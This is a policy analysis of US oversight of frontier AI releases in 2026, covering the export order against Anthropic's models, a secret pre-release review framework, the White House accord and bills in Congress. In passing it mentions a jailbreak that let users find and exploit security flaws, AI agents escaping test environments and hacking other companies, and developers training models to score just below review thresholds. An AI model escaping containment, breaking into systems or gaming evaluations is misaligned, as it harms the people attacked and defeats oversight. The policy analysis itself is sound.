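On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department about Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its most powerful models at the time. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company had to suspend access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees.

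Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, a private notice to a company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. The department often sends such letters to stop sales of chips or chip-making equipment to specific Chinese customers, and they often precede broader public restrictions. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) calls this letter's breadth unprecedented because it covered foreign nationals everywhere and models that had previously needed no export licence.

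CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) points out that Lutnick did not order a general shutdown. Anthropic switched the models off for everyone because it could not block only foreign users at short notice. An online service may know a customer's billing address, but it rarely knows the nationality of each employee who types a prompt. If an American hospital employed an engineer on a work visa, for example, a single question from that engineer could have been an unlicensed export. Anthropic's other models stayed available.

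#### The government's reasons and Anthropic's reply

The government acted after another company complained. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that the complaint concerned a way to bypass the models' safeguards. The method reportedly let users find previously unknown security flaws and write code to exploit them. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* identifies the company as Amazon and reports that the administration believed Anthropic had not taken the problem seriously.

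Anthropic said the letter did not explain the national security concern in detail. The company called the weaknesses minor and common to other AI models. It had designed Fable 5's safeguards to make jailbreaks either narrow or expensive, and it monitored use to shut attacks down (Padmanabhan (2026), in *US tells Anthropic to suspend Fable 5, Mythos 5 access*).

Both sides could be right about the facts. A jailbreak that is harmless in a weak model may be serious in one that can break into a network, so it matters little that other models share the flaw. But a rule against releasing any model with a known jailbreak would stop most releases. Even OpenAI's biological safeguards, which UK AISI had helped strengthen, allowed some universal jailbreaks. A fair decision would compare how much skill an attack needs and how much damage it allows, but the government published no such comparison.

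Commerce also did not explain why it had singled out Anthropic. The Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, had designated the company a supply-chain risk in February, and some observers suspected that the export order was part of the same dispute. Just Security argued that Commerce could end the speculation by publishing guidance on the threat and what a company had to do about it.

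Accounts of the role played by the US centre, CAISI, conflict, and the first-hand evidence does not settle the question. Transformer reported that CAISI had apparently tested the model days before the order but had little effect on the decision. According to Axios, the Commerce Department said in its 26 June letter relaxing the order that it had evaluated "diversion risks", the chance that the models would reach the wrong users. CAISI is part of that department and may have done some of this work, but the passages Axios quotes do not credit it. Amazon's complaint is the better-documented cause of the original order. At most, CAISI's results probably helped officials decide when to relax the controls.

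#### The legal doubts

Lutnick relied on two provisions. The first, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second, in the department's export regulations, allows the department to require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

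The order went well beyond the usual reach of the second provision because it covered every foreign person, including a Canadian accountant as well as a Russian intelligence officer. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the department some factual basis for worrying about foreign spies, but it found no precedent for using that worry to require a licence for all foreign persons.

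A more basic doubt is whether someone who uses a model over the internet receives an export at all. Giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as a "deemed export" to that person's home country, but only if the technology is released. A customer who sends Fable 5 a question gets an answer but never sees the weights, architecture or source code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls it a considerable stretch to treat such an exchange as a release. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, the department had treated remote use of cloud software as outside the export rules.

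The department's best answer is probably distillation, in which someone asks a model a huge number of questions and trains another model on the answers. Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories of extracting its models' abilities this way. On this argument, access amounts to a release if it lets a rival copy much of the technology. But the export rules do not count sharing object code (the version of a program that a computer runs) as a deemed export, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

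The law professor Alan Rozenshtein has suggested that a model's individual answers could instead be controlled technology if they contained information necessary to make a controlled item. This would avoid the problem of release, since the user receives the answer. However, Lutnick's letter restricted whole models and did not name any controlled items that they help to make.

Congress was also considering a Remote Access Security Act, which would give the department power over remote access to controlled items. Mayer Brown takes the bill as a sign that legislators thought the department lacked this power. However, legislators sometimes pass a law to remove doubt about a power that already exists.

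Legion LegalTech, a Fable 5 customer with employees in Canada, was the first to raise these doubts in court. It sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that the order exceeded the department's authority.

#### The partial release and the withdrawal

On 26 June Lutnick exempted Mythos 5 from the licence requirement for organisations on an approved list, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign staff. Anthropic said the approved organisations operated and defended critical infrastructure in the United States. The restrictions on Fable 5 did not change. Lutnick reserved the right to alter the list at any time and to reconsider the licence terms if circumstances changed.

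He also wrote in his letter that Anthropic had agreed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" for the two models, but he did not elaborate. Axios reported that the company was separately discussing a formal policy for dealing with security concerns before a release. Commerce withdrew the order on 30 June, eighteen days after imposing it.

For those eighteen days, the government came closer to having power over releases than it had under any testing agreement. This power applied only after the models were on sale, its legal basis was doubtful, and on paper it covered only foreigners. But it did not depend on Anthropic's consent, and the company complied the same day.

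Anthropic's testing agreement did not protect the company. A developer that submits a model to CAISI does not get a safe harbour like the one foreign investors get by filing voluntarily. After June 2026, developers had a strong reason to seek that protection elsewhere.

### OpenAI's staged release of GPT-5.6

On the day Lutnick partly relaxed the order against Anthropic, OpenAI announced a restricted launch of GPT-5.6. It had already shown the government what the models could do. At the government's request, it released them first to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. Mayer Brown quotes the announcement, without naming OpenAI, as evidence that officials were using negotiation alongside formal directives.

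OpenAI agreed to all of this, but a competitor had lost its two best models two weeks earlier. Neither a statute nor the June order required it to agree, and the formal framework did not yet exist. OpenAI may also have shared the government's concerns, since it had its own reasons to keep a model with strong hacking abilities away from criminals. Outsiders cannot tell how much the threat of an export order influenced its decision.

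OpenAI objected to making the arrangement permanent. It called the restricted launch a "short-term step" towards broader availability in the following weeks, and said government reviews of this kind were not sustainable. It wanted a repeatable process for future releases and was helping the administration develop one. A company that has to negotiate each launch separately can't tell customers when a product will arrive, and a competitor with better connections may be able to release sooner.

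The two cases show how much the form of government influence varied within the same month:

| | Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | OpenAI's GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Form of intervention | Export licence requirement | Request |
| Timing | After release | Before broad release |
| Legal penalty for refusing | Yes | None |
| Who got access first | For Mythos 5, organisations on the government's list | Partners whose names OpenAI had shared |
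| Published criteria | None | None |

### The August framework

The voluntary framework required by the June order was supposed to provide the repeatable process that OpenAI wanted. The Office of the National Cyber Director, part of the White House, reportedly sent a draft to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which jointly submitted edits, according to Data Privacy + Security Insider. Officials finished the framework by 1 August and went through it with a group of companies at the White House on 4 August. Fortune (2026) reported that those companies agreed to it.

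The administration has not published any of the framework. The June order required it to cover confidentiality, cybersecurity, intellectual property and the risk of leaks by insiders, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). People briefed on the White House meetings said in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the framework defined a covered frontier model as a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but did not clearly define "state-of-the-art". The framework left out open models.

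Leaving out open models is hard to defend on security grounds, since nobody can recall one after its release. The administration may have had practical reasons, because many of the most capable open-weight models come from Chinese companies, which would be unlikely to give them to the NSA, and reviewing only American open models could put their developers at a disadvantage. But an American company could still publish the weights of a model with dangerous hacking abilities without going through the framework.

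The framework was still secret on 10 September, when CBS News reported on it. Protect Democracy's lawsuit sought the text, the identities of the trusted partners and records of the legal authority behind it. The case produced an early release of 132 pages, but officials had blacked out nearly all of them (Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*). More than two dozen organisations from the left and right also asked the White House to publish the framework, according to Semafor.

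On 30 October the government refused to release any of the 30 records it had found on its AI pre-release review framework. It had to list them, and Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises the list. The framework is a seven-page document dated 31 July. Another record is a seven-page draft executive order dated 24 May, three days after Trump rejected the earlier version. The government cited this draft as its record on the framework's legal authority. The text had still not appeared in early November.

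The other 28 records are messages to AI companies, dated between 25 June and 17 September, that name trusted partners cleared to receive a covered model before its release. The government said it derived these names from confidential customer lists it had received for national security purposes. Officials were still clearing early customers twelve weeks later, so OpenAI's "short-term step" looks less temporary than the company hoped. The list does not show which companies received the messages or whether officials rejected any customers.

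In *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, written for Protect Democracy, Allen (2026) argues that the executive branch now chooses which companies can release their products, without any legal authority. That claim goes further than the public evidence supports. The government needs little legal authority to accept a model that a company offers, and the June order includes an express statement that it creates no preclearance requirement. Allen's concern is more persuasive about customers, since officials do clear the first organisations to get a model. It would also be more persuasive about releases if developers took part mainly because they feared an export order.

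The security argument for secrecy applies to only part of the framework. Publishing the exact benchmark might help a developer train a model to stay just below the threshold, or reveal to an adversary what American models can do. The June order classified the benchmark but did not require the framework to be secret too. Publishing deadlines, the procedure for choosing partners and a way to challenge a decision would do little to help an attacker. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, quoted in Fortune, called the secrecy "baffling" and objected to rules that were both secret and voluntary.

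Secrecy also makes the framework less useful as preparation for legislation. Legislators can't copy a procedure that only the administration and a few companies have read, and other developers can't learn to comply with it. The companies that commented on the draft have an advantage because they know the terms and may have shaped them to suit their own products.

### The White House accord

On 29 September Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) describes the one-page accord as a light regulatory approach based on what Trump called self-policing.

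Each signatory promised to:

- adopt internal controls that monitor its models during training and use for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and stop them from hacking or gaining unintended access to systems;
- give an internal team the job of checking that these controls work and fixing any problems;
- hire an independent external auditor;
- have an independent committee of its board oversee the internal team and review the auditor's reports.

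None of these promises gives the government a model to test. The accord's signatories also differ from the companies with testing agreements. Meta and Nvidia signed the accord but have no announced agreement with the US centre, while Microsoft has an agreement but is not one of the accord's six signatories.

Sanger compares the accord with Biden's 2023 pledges, which also relied on companies to monitor themselves. He finds one advance, a commitment to put outside experts in the development process with the power to blow the whistle. The accord followed a summer in which AI agents escaped their test environments and broke into other companies' systems, which the 2023 pledges had not prevented.

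The accord set no deadlines, but the administration added some on 3 December, when members of its AI task force met the signatories. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), each company agreed that by 31 December it would form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce a process for introducing the controls. The companies also committed to having minimum standards for the controls in place by 31 January 2027, and would "aim" to have their board committees meet by then.

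These deadlines make the accord easier to check, because by February anyone can ask a company who its auditor is, but they don't make it binding. Trump called the accord morally binding, and it contains no penalties. The companies also choose and pay their own auditors, who don't need a government licence and have a reason to soften their criticism if they depend on a developer for work.

American consumer law forbids companies to deceive the public, so the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) might act against a developer that announced safety controls and did not introduce them. Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* raises this possibility and suggests it could give the government enough power to punish bad actors. A case would be easiest if a company had falsely claimed to have hired an auditor. It would be much harder if the company had introduced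 weak controls, because the accord does not define how strong they must be.

Enforcement would also depend on the administration's wishes, since the FTC's chairman sits on the same task force. In October the task force warned developers that they might face consequences if they failed to report and fix security incidents. But at a meeting a month later, its officials recommended that agencies limit companies' liability for cyber incidents for 12 months, because the threat of penalties might discourage reporting, according to the Egyptian newspaper Shorouk News, relaying Bloomberg. At the same meeting, Lutnick and two White House officials discussed pre-release testing, which was still voluntary.

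### More influence without settled authority

The government gained considerable influence over releases in 2026. It obtained early access to models, influenced who received them first, and in one case made a company withdraw two products. But developers still have no legal duty to give it access, and it has published neither criteria nor a settled procedure. Only the export order had legal force against an unwilling developer, so most of the change does not meet the definition of hardening.

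This arguably prepares the ground for a statute. The June order divides the problem into notice, classification, government access and release to partners, and a legislator could make each step compulsory. The House bill for mandatory reviews, introduced in November, uses the same 30-day period and the same agency, the NSA (MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*). This supports the precursor claim, although the bill borrows its wording from an executive order and not from the US centre's agreements.

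The events of June also gave developers a reason to want legislation. A company that had preferred voluntary cooperation to a testing law now has to consider the risk of a sudden letter from the government. A statute with deadlines, published criteria and a right of appeal could protect a developer as well as burden it. OpenAI's request for a repeatable process and Anthropic's talks about a formal policy both fit this reasoning, but neither amounts to a request for a legal duty to submit models.

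The opposing case is that the administration already gets most of what it wants and would lose flexibility under a statute. A law might force it to explain why it had restricted one company's model and not another's, or to let a developer launch after a fixed period, neither of which is required in secret negotiations. The companies that helped draft the framework may also prefer its terms to whatever Congress might add.

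Opponents of regulation can also use voluntary measures as an argument. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, wrote that public commitments that the FTC could enforce might ease some of the concerns behind calls for further AI regulation. This is only modest support for the substitution claim, because the institute usually opposes regulation and was writing about the accord, not government testing.

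On balance, the 2026 measures probably reduce the immediate pressure for a statute. No major developer has publicly refused to take part, so there is no obvious gap like those that preceded the older rules. The framework's secrecy also reduces the pressure, because Congress would have trouble finding out what the review had missed.

Developers have reason to cooperate partly because the export order showed them what the Commerce Department can do, but the order's legal basis is weak. If a court ruled that access to a model is not an export, the department would lose much of that leverage, and an administration that still wanted it would have to ask Congress. If a court upheld the department's view that it is, officials could stop foreign access to almost any American model without testing it first, and would have even less reason to seek a law that limited them.

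## Bills in Congress to codify the centre or require testing

Congress had two main kinds of bill before it in 2026. The first would write the US centre into statute but leave testing voluntary. The second would require developers to accept outside review, though the reviewer is sometimes a private company and the review does not always come before release. None of these bills had become law by early December 2026.

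### A statute for a voluntary centre

The House Science Committee unanimously approved the AI Security and Innovation Act on 25 June, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026) would establish a Center for AI Security and Innovation within NIST, giving the office its fourth name.

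The centre would evaluate American and foreign adversaries' models, compare the two sides' progress and help write voluntary standards. It would also set up a process for developers to sign voluntary agreements for classified or unclassified evaluations. The evaluations would cover risks to national or economic security, including cyber-attacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats.

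The Act would give the testing agreements a basis in statute for the first time. But a developer could still refuse to sign, and the Act denies the centre any regulatory, rulemaking or enforcement authority.

The Act would also bar federal, state and local governments from regulating a developer's related activities using information the developer gave the centre. For example, if a company handed over internal documents describing a serious flaw in its safeguards, the Commerce Department could not rely on those documents to restrict the model. It is less clear whether the clause covers a test score that the centre's own staff produced.

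This clause has a sensible purpose, because companies share less when they expect an agency to use the information against them. But it weakens the argument that voluntary testing prepares the way for law. The centre's staff could become as skilled as any regulator's while much of their evidence about particular models remained unavailable to regulators.

The Act would do little to protect the centre from its own government. The Commerce secretary would have to appoint a director within three months, but the text sets no fixed term and no limits on dismissal. The director "may" publish evaluations but need not, so the Act would not have prevented the publication halt of June 2026. The centre would gain a guaranteed place in White House discussions of AI policy and would send Congress an annual report. Transformer argues that a statute would make it harder for a hostile administration to get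 rid of the centre. It probably would, but it would do much less to prevent interference of the kind that took place in 2026.

The Act authorises $20 million a year through 2032, twice what Congress appropriated for 2026, but Congress would still have to provide the money each year. The sponsor, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, called the sum insufficient. Roll Call reports that he offered and then withdrew two amendments, one to raise it to $100 million and another to remove a cap of 15 on specially paid technical experts. Transformer's sources blamed a procedural rule that stops bills from exceeding a ceiling set by the House Appropriations Committee. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Transformer that $20 million would let the centre do roughly what it does now, slightly better.

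The Act says the secretary "may" study whether to move the centre elsewhere in the Commerce Department or make it an agency of its own. The study could also recommend additional authority and funding. Some legislators have considered moving the centre to the Departments of Energy, War or State, according to Transformer, partly because Commerce's mission to promote growth can conflict with safety. But the study is optional, so a secretary who wanted to keep the centre as it is could skip it. The whole section of law would expire five years after enactment.

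A Senate bill, the *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (U.S. Congress, 2026), takes a similar approach. Its first title covers voluntary standards, metrics and evaluation tools.

### Licensed auditors

In June, Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, had released a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act that proposed a larger role for the centre. In Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), they called that week's executive order an important step but said many people were asking whether the law could keep up. They used a voluntary programme to argue for legislation, the opposite of what the substitution claim predicts.

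The draft would require developers with more than $500 million in revenue to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. These developers would also have to hire an independent verification organisation, a private auditor that checks whether the company follows its framework and whether the framework is good enough.

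The centre would license these auditors, receive their reports and revoke the licences of any that lost their independence or used obsolete methods. It would have $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, plus fees from auditors and large developers. The centre would therefore regulate testers and influence models only indirectly. Companies would have to hire an auditor but, as Transformer points out, would not have to follow its recommendations.

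The draft would require large developers to give the maintainers of critical open-source software access to a model so that the maintainers can find and fix flaws in their code. The summary describes no similar duty to give the government a model before release.

### What the FRONTIER Act requires

Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July, two days after news that OpenAI's models had autonomously hacked another company. The incident did not prompt the bill. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026) says the bill was developed as part of the Great American AI Act.

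The text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a frontier model by the 10^26 operations that Biden's order used, and places heavier duties on larger companies:

- Every frontier developer must publish a report on a new model's uses, limits and risk assessments by the time it releases the model.
- A developer with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years must also register, publish a safety framework and pay for an annual outside audit.
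- A developer with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending must also retain a licensed verification organisation for continuous assessment.

The verification organisation would have access to unredacted records, staff and systems, and would also cover models the company uses only internally. It would report at least every six months to the company and to a new under secretary of commerce for AI security. The company would have 14 days to explain how it was responding, but it could launch a model without waiting for a favourable report.

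The bill attempts to set a pass mark, which government testers have avoided doing. It treats a developer's safeguards as acceptable if they ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This standard would be hard to apply. An auditor might estimate how much a model helps a novice develop a biological weapon, but would then have to compare that danger with the model's value to medicine.

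#### Emergency orders

The bill's strongest power would let the Commerce secretary suspend or restrict a model's development, internal use or release if the model presented an imminent catastrophic risk. The risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident, and must arise in one of a few ways, such as the model helping with a weapon or evading control.

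The secretary would start with a provisional order. If the secretary served one on 1 March, the developer would have until 11 March to request a hearing, and the secretary would have 30 days to decide. The order would lapse by 15 April unless the secretary had made a written finding and issued a final order. A final order would last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it only on a new finding. Violations could cost $10 million a day, and wilful violators could face ten years in prison.

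Courts could not review the provisional order until the final order was issued, except on constitutional grounds. The export order against Anthropic lasted 18 days, so under this bill a similar restriction could begin and end before a judge considered its merits. But the developer would get written reasons and a hearing, with the burden of proof on the secretary. The June letter provided none of these.

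The bill would make these orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That would rule out some improvised uses of other laws. The bill might not have stopped the order against Anthropic, because Commerce could have said the order was meant to keep foreign spies from using the model, not to prevent an imminent catastrophe.

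The FRONTIER Act would create a narrow power over release without requiring a government test. Developers would have to give access to private verifiers, and officials would see the verifiers' reports. The US centre does not appear in the bill's text.

### The trade over state law

Both bills that Obernolte and Trahan wrote together offer developers preemption in return for federal oversight. Federal law would override state law, so a developer would face one set of rules instead of several. Supporters of strong state laws would give them up in exchange for nationwide federal rules.

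The draft Great American AI Act would have overridden, for three years, any state law specifically aimed at the development of AI models, though not general laws or rules on how people use AI. Most Democrats found this too broad, and Transformer reported that the provision had left the draft with almost no chance of passing in that Congress.

The FRONTIER Act narrows the preemption to three subjects: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing, and incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan lists California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 as targets. Unlike the earlier draft, the bill sets no end date.

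The auditing clause would also bar states from imposing new requirements that developers give outsiders a model for catastrophic-risk evaluation or obtain approval before releasing it. States therefore probably could not introduce compulsory pre-deployment testing, even though the federal government would have no such test of its own.

Not all developers want the broadest possible preemption. Anthropic's Dario Amodei called an earlier proposal for a ten-year ban on state AI regulation "too blunt", according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. He urged Congress to make developers disclose their testing methods and publish plans for reducing risks before release. That would have put a legal duty on Anthropic, but a much weaker one than having to submit a model to the government.

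By November 2026 Trahan was rewriting the bill to override only state laws less strict than the federal one, according to Politico reporting summarised in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). States could then pass stricter laws than Congress. Companies would also face disclosure and audit rules on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI systems to develop their own successors with little human involvement. Obernolte had not signed on, and Trahan was considering going ahead without him. Her changes would remove much of what developers and Republicans were supposed to get from the trade.

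### A compulsory review by the National Security Agency

The American AI Security Act would require a government review before release. Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced it on 10 November 2026. According to MeriTalk, the Commerce Department would write regulations for "covered foundation models" together with the Defense Department, the NSA and other officials. MeriTalk does not give the threshold for a model to be covered.

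Developers would have to give the NSA access to each covered model before its first release, and again before deploying a substantially modified version. They would also have to supply information on the model's training, their own safety tests and their deployment plans. The NSA would look for abilities that could enable serious cyber-attacks or help someone make a chemical, biological or radiological weapon.

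The agency would have 30 days to review a model and could get 30 more. The developer could generally release the model only if it carried out the NSA's recommendations, but it could release the model anyway if the government missed the deadline.

This default protects companies from indefinite delay. It also makes the agency's workload a safety problem, since an agency with too many models and too few specialists would let some through unexamined. An agency near the deadline might issue cautious recommendations just to keep control of the release. American merger law sets a similar deadline. Companies notify the government and can usually complete the deal when the waiting period ends, but regulators can still sue afterwards.

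A Senate bill of December 2024 proposed an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office and would have prohibited developers from deploying risky models, according to AGORA's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024). The bill lapsed. In September 2025, Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal introduced a Senate bill to make developers of advanced systems take part in an Energy Department evaluation programme. A developer that deployed a system without complying would be fined at least $1 million a day.

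The Hawley-Blumenthal bill makes release conditional on taking part in the programme and supplying what the department asks for, but not on getting a good result. The American AI Security Act generally also requires developers to act on the findings, and in exchange it gives them a deadline.

### What the bills take from the agreements

| | Reviewing body | Risks tested | Time allowed | Consequence of a bad result |
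|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing agreements | US centre, with help from other agencies | Mainly cyber, biological and chemical | No announced minimum | Developer decides |
| Executive order of June 2026 | NSA and other agencies | Hacking ability | Up to 30 days before release to partners | Developer decides |
| AI Security and Innovation Act | US centre | Cyber, chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and economic | No minimum | Developer decides |
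| FRONTIER Act | Licensed private verifiers | Mass casualties or damage above $1 billion | Continuous assessment, with no wait before release | Recommendations; emergency order if the risk is imminent |
| American AI Security Act | NSA | Cyber, chemical, biological and radiological | 30 days, with a possible 30 more | Release generally depends on following recommendations |

The AI Security and Innovation Act is by far the closest to the agreements. It keeps the same tester, covers much the same risks, allows classified tests and lets developers refuse. The American AI Security Act also provides for access before release and covers most of the same risks, but it takes its timetable and reviewing agency from the June order. It also addresses several matters that the announced agreements leave open, including modified models and what the developer must do about a bad result.

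No sponsor appears to have taken a detailed access procedure from the agreements. For example, the published accounts of the American AI Security Act do not mention model versions without safeguards. Since the agreements are confidential, legislators may not know which terms are worth copying.

The bills could also conflict. Under the FRONTIER Act, no other law could authorise a restriction based on imminent catastrophic risk unless it expressly referred to the FRONTIER Act's emergency powers. If Congress passed both bills without adding that reference, a developer could argue that some of the NSA's recommendations were unenforceable. The NSA could reply that it was acting on a dangerous capability rather than an imminent risk, but Congress would do better to settle the question in the legislation.

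### Expertise and authority

The centre has tested frontier models since 2024, but the bill to make testing compulsory would assign the review to the NSA. The two older bills would also give the task to other bodies, one to a new office and the other to the Energy Department. This is some evidence against the claim that an agency gains authority by first building expertise.

The NSA was probably chosen because it has cleared staff, secret intelligence about foreign hackers and far more money than the centre, and because the June order had already put it in charge of classifying models. Congress's committee structure probably matters too. Gottheimer is the senior Democrat on the House intelligence subcommittee that oversees the NSA, while the Science Committee, which oversees NIST, approved the bill for the centre.

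The centre's staff could still advise the Commerce Department on the regulations, or the NSA could borrow the staff and their methods. A company that has already dealt with CAISI will also find a compulsory review more familiar. But advising another agency is a smaller role than holding the power, and the centre might be unable to share some of what it knows if the AI Security and Innovation Act's limit on regulatory use became law.

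Other proposals fit the claim better. The Great American AI Act would have let the centre license auditors, which requires staff who can recognise a good test. Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, has proposed a SAFE AI Act under which NIST would lead a process to test and verify models, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The centre's record seems to make it an obvious choice to run voluntary testing and technical oversight, but not to hold the power to keep a commercial product back on national security grounds.

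### Arguments over compulsion

The basic argument for requiring testing is that a developer can withdraw from a voluntary review just when it matters most. Rep. Josh Gottheimer called the June order a step in the right direction but said it "lacks real teeth" (Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer, *Gottheimer Statement on White House AI Executive Order*, 2026). According to MeriTalk, he also argues that private testing firms can help developers but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace a government review.

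The most obvious drawback is delay. During a month's wait, a developer can lose sales, and security teams can miss out on a model that would help them find flaws before attackers do. However, much of the review could overlap with the developer's own testing, and the June order already invites companies to give the government up to 30 days. Updates are a harder problem. If a developer changed a model every month and each change counted as substantial, the model would be under review almost continuously. A workable law would need a quick procedure for small changes.

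Access also creates a risk of leaks, because a government that examines every frontier model becomes an attractive target for spies. The NSA is experienced in handling secrets, but attackers have obtained hacking tools widely attributed to it, including one that criminals used in the 2017 WannaCry attack. The danger would be smaller if testers worked through the developer's servers and never held a copy of the weights, although some classified tests may have to take place on government computers. The FRONTIER Act sets a sensible precedent by letting developers impose security rules on their verifiers.

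The government may not have enough staff for compulsory reviews. CAISI has a few dozen staff, and the bill to codify it would limit it to 15 specially paid experts. A law could provide funding, and it would not need to cover many models, since only a few companies can afford to train them. But under the American AI Security Act, a staff shortage would harm safety more than industry, because the developer could release its model when the review period ended, even if the review was unfinished.

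The argument about China is that American companies would have to wait while their Chinese competitors would not. It has some force, because UK AISI estimates that open-weight models trail the best closed ones in hacking ability by four to seven months, and a 60-day review would equal about half of a four-month lead. However, the company could continue its research while the review delayed the model's release. A later release would also give foreign developers less time to copy the model's abilities from its answers. The objection is strongest for commercial competition, since a customer who can't yet get an American model may well choose a Chinese one.

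A developer might also evade the law by training a model to score just below a threshold, keeping a dangerous model for internal use, or calling a public release a test. The FRONTIER Act covers internal use, but its definition of deployment excludes making a model available mainly to develop or evaluate it, and a company might claim that exception for an "experimental" public launch. No statute will close every gap of this kind, but a legal requirement still lets officials penalize the violations they find. Under the voluntary agreements, a developer can use most of these tactics without breaking any rule.

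Unequal treatment could take two forms. First, officials could be harsher on a company they disliked, a serious worry after the White House's quarrel with Anthropic. Written criteria, deadlines and appeals would reduce this risk compared with private letters and negotiations, but not remove it. Second, thresholds can treat similar companies differently. Under the FRONTIER Act, a start-up that had spent $15 billion on AI but earned only $1 billion would not need a continuous verifier, even if its model were the most dangerous on the market. Such a company could presumably pay for an auditor, so the revenue test would spare more than just the companies that can't afford the process.

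These objections are better reasons to write a compulsory law carefully than to reject one. Leaks and capacity seem the hardest to fix by drafting, because both depend on how well the government runs the programme after the law passes.

### Prospects after the November 2026 elections

The Democrats won control of both chambers in November. According to Lau and colleagues, their majorities as of 1 December were at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. The new Congress begins in January 2027. Any bill that has not passed by then lapses, and its supporters must introduce it again.

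AI mattered in the campaign, but the result is weak evidence that the public wants model testing. According to Crowell & Moring, 56% of voters in one exit poll called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. The question combined two subjects, and many voters may have been thinking about electricity bills, since voters that day also approved more than 40 local or state measures to restrict data centres.

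A House majority can pass a bill without help from the other party. In the Senate, most bills need 60 votes to end debate, so all 56 Democrats would need four Republicans to join them. Rob Wiblin, a podcast host at the non-profit 80,000 Hours who favours strong AI regulation, thinks an AI bill could probably reach 60. There is some evidence for this, since Hawley is a Republican and both the FRONTIER Act and the American AI Security Act have sponsors from each party.

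The president's veto is a much higher barrier. Overriding it takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if everyone votes. On the December figures, a united Democratic party would need 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators. Wiblin expects this to be very difficult at the current level of concern, because Trump opposes binding AI regulation. But Bullock notes in the legal publication Lawfare that in the spring senior officials were considering a mandatory regime like the FDA's, so the White House's position may not be completely fixed.

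Congress can attach measures to a bill that a president is reluctant to veto, such as the annual defence bill, as it did with the 2018 changes to foreign investment screening. Wiblin thinks proper funding for the centre is the most obvious measure to attach. A bill to codify the centre would also suit this route, because it creates no regulatory power and has already won a unanimous committee vote. In late 2026, however, the effort to add AI measures to the defence bill focused on chip exports to China.

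The Democrats can also use hearings and subpoenas, which don't need the president's signature. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) predicts questions about the centre's changed mission, its model evaluations and its independence. Legislators could learn from the answers what two years of voluntary testing found and which developers, if any, held back. That would help them decide which terms to write into law.

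More than two dozen House members from both parties have formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus to help write bills and respond to incidents. House leaders have not yet decided which committees will handle AI. Some incoming committee leaders have lobbied against a special AI committee because it would take work away from their own committees. The decision matters for testing because each committee may well continue to favour the agencies it oversees.

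An accident could change the numbers quickly, as Bullock and Wiblin have argued, but alarm was not enough in 2026. After the attack by OpenAI's models became public in July, lawmakers pressed for incident reports and mandatory tests (Office of Rep. Lieu, *House AI kill switch bill unveiled OpenAI hack raises alarms*). Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, then sought a September committee session to add language on containing AI systems to the FRONTIER Act (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*). By December the bill's two main authors disagreed about its contents.

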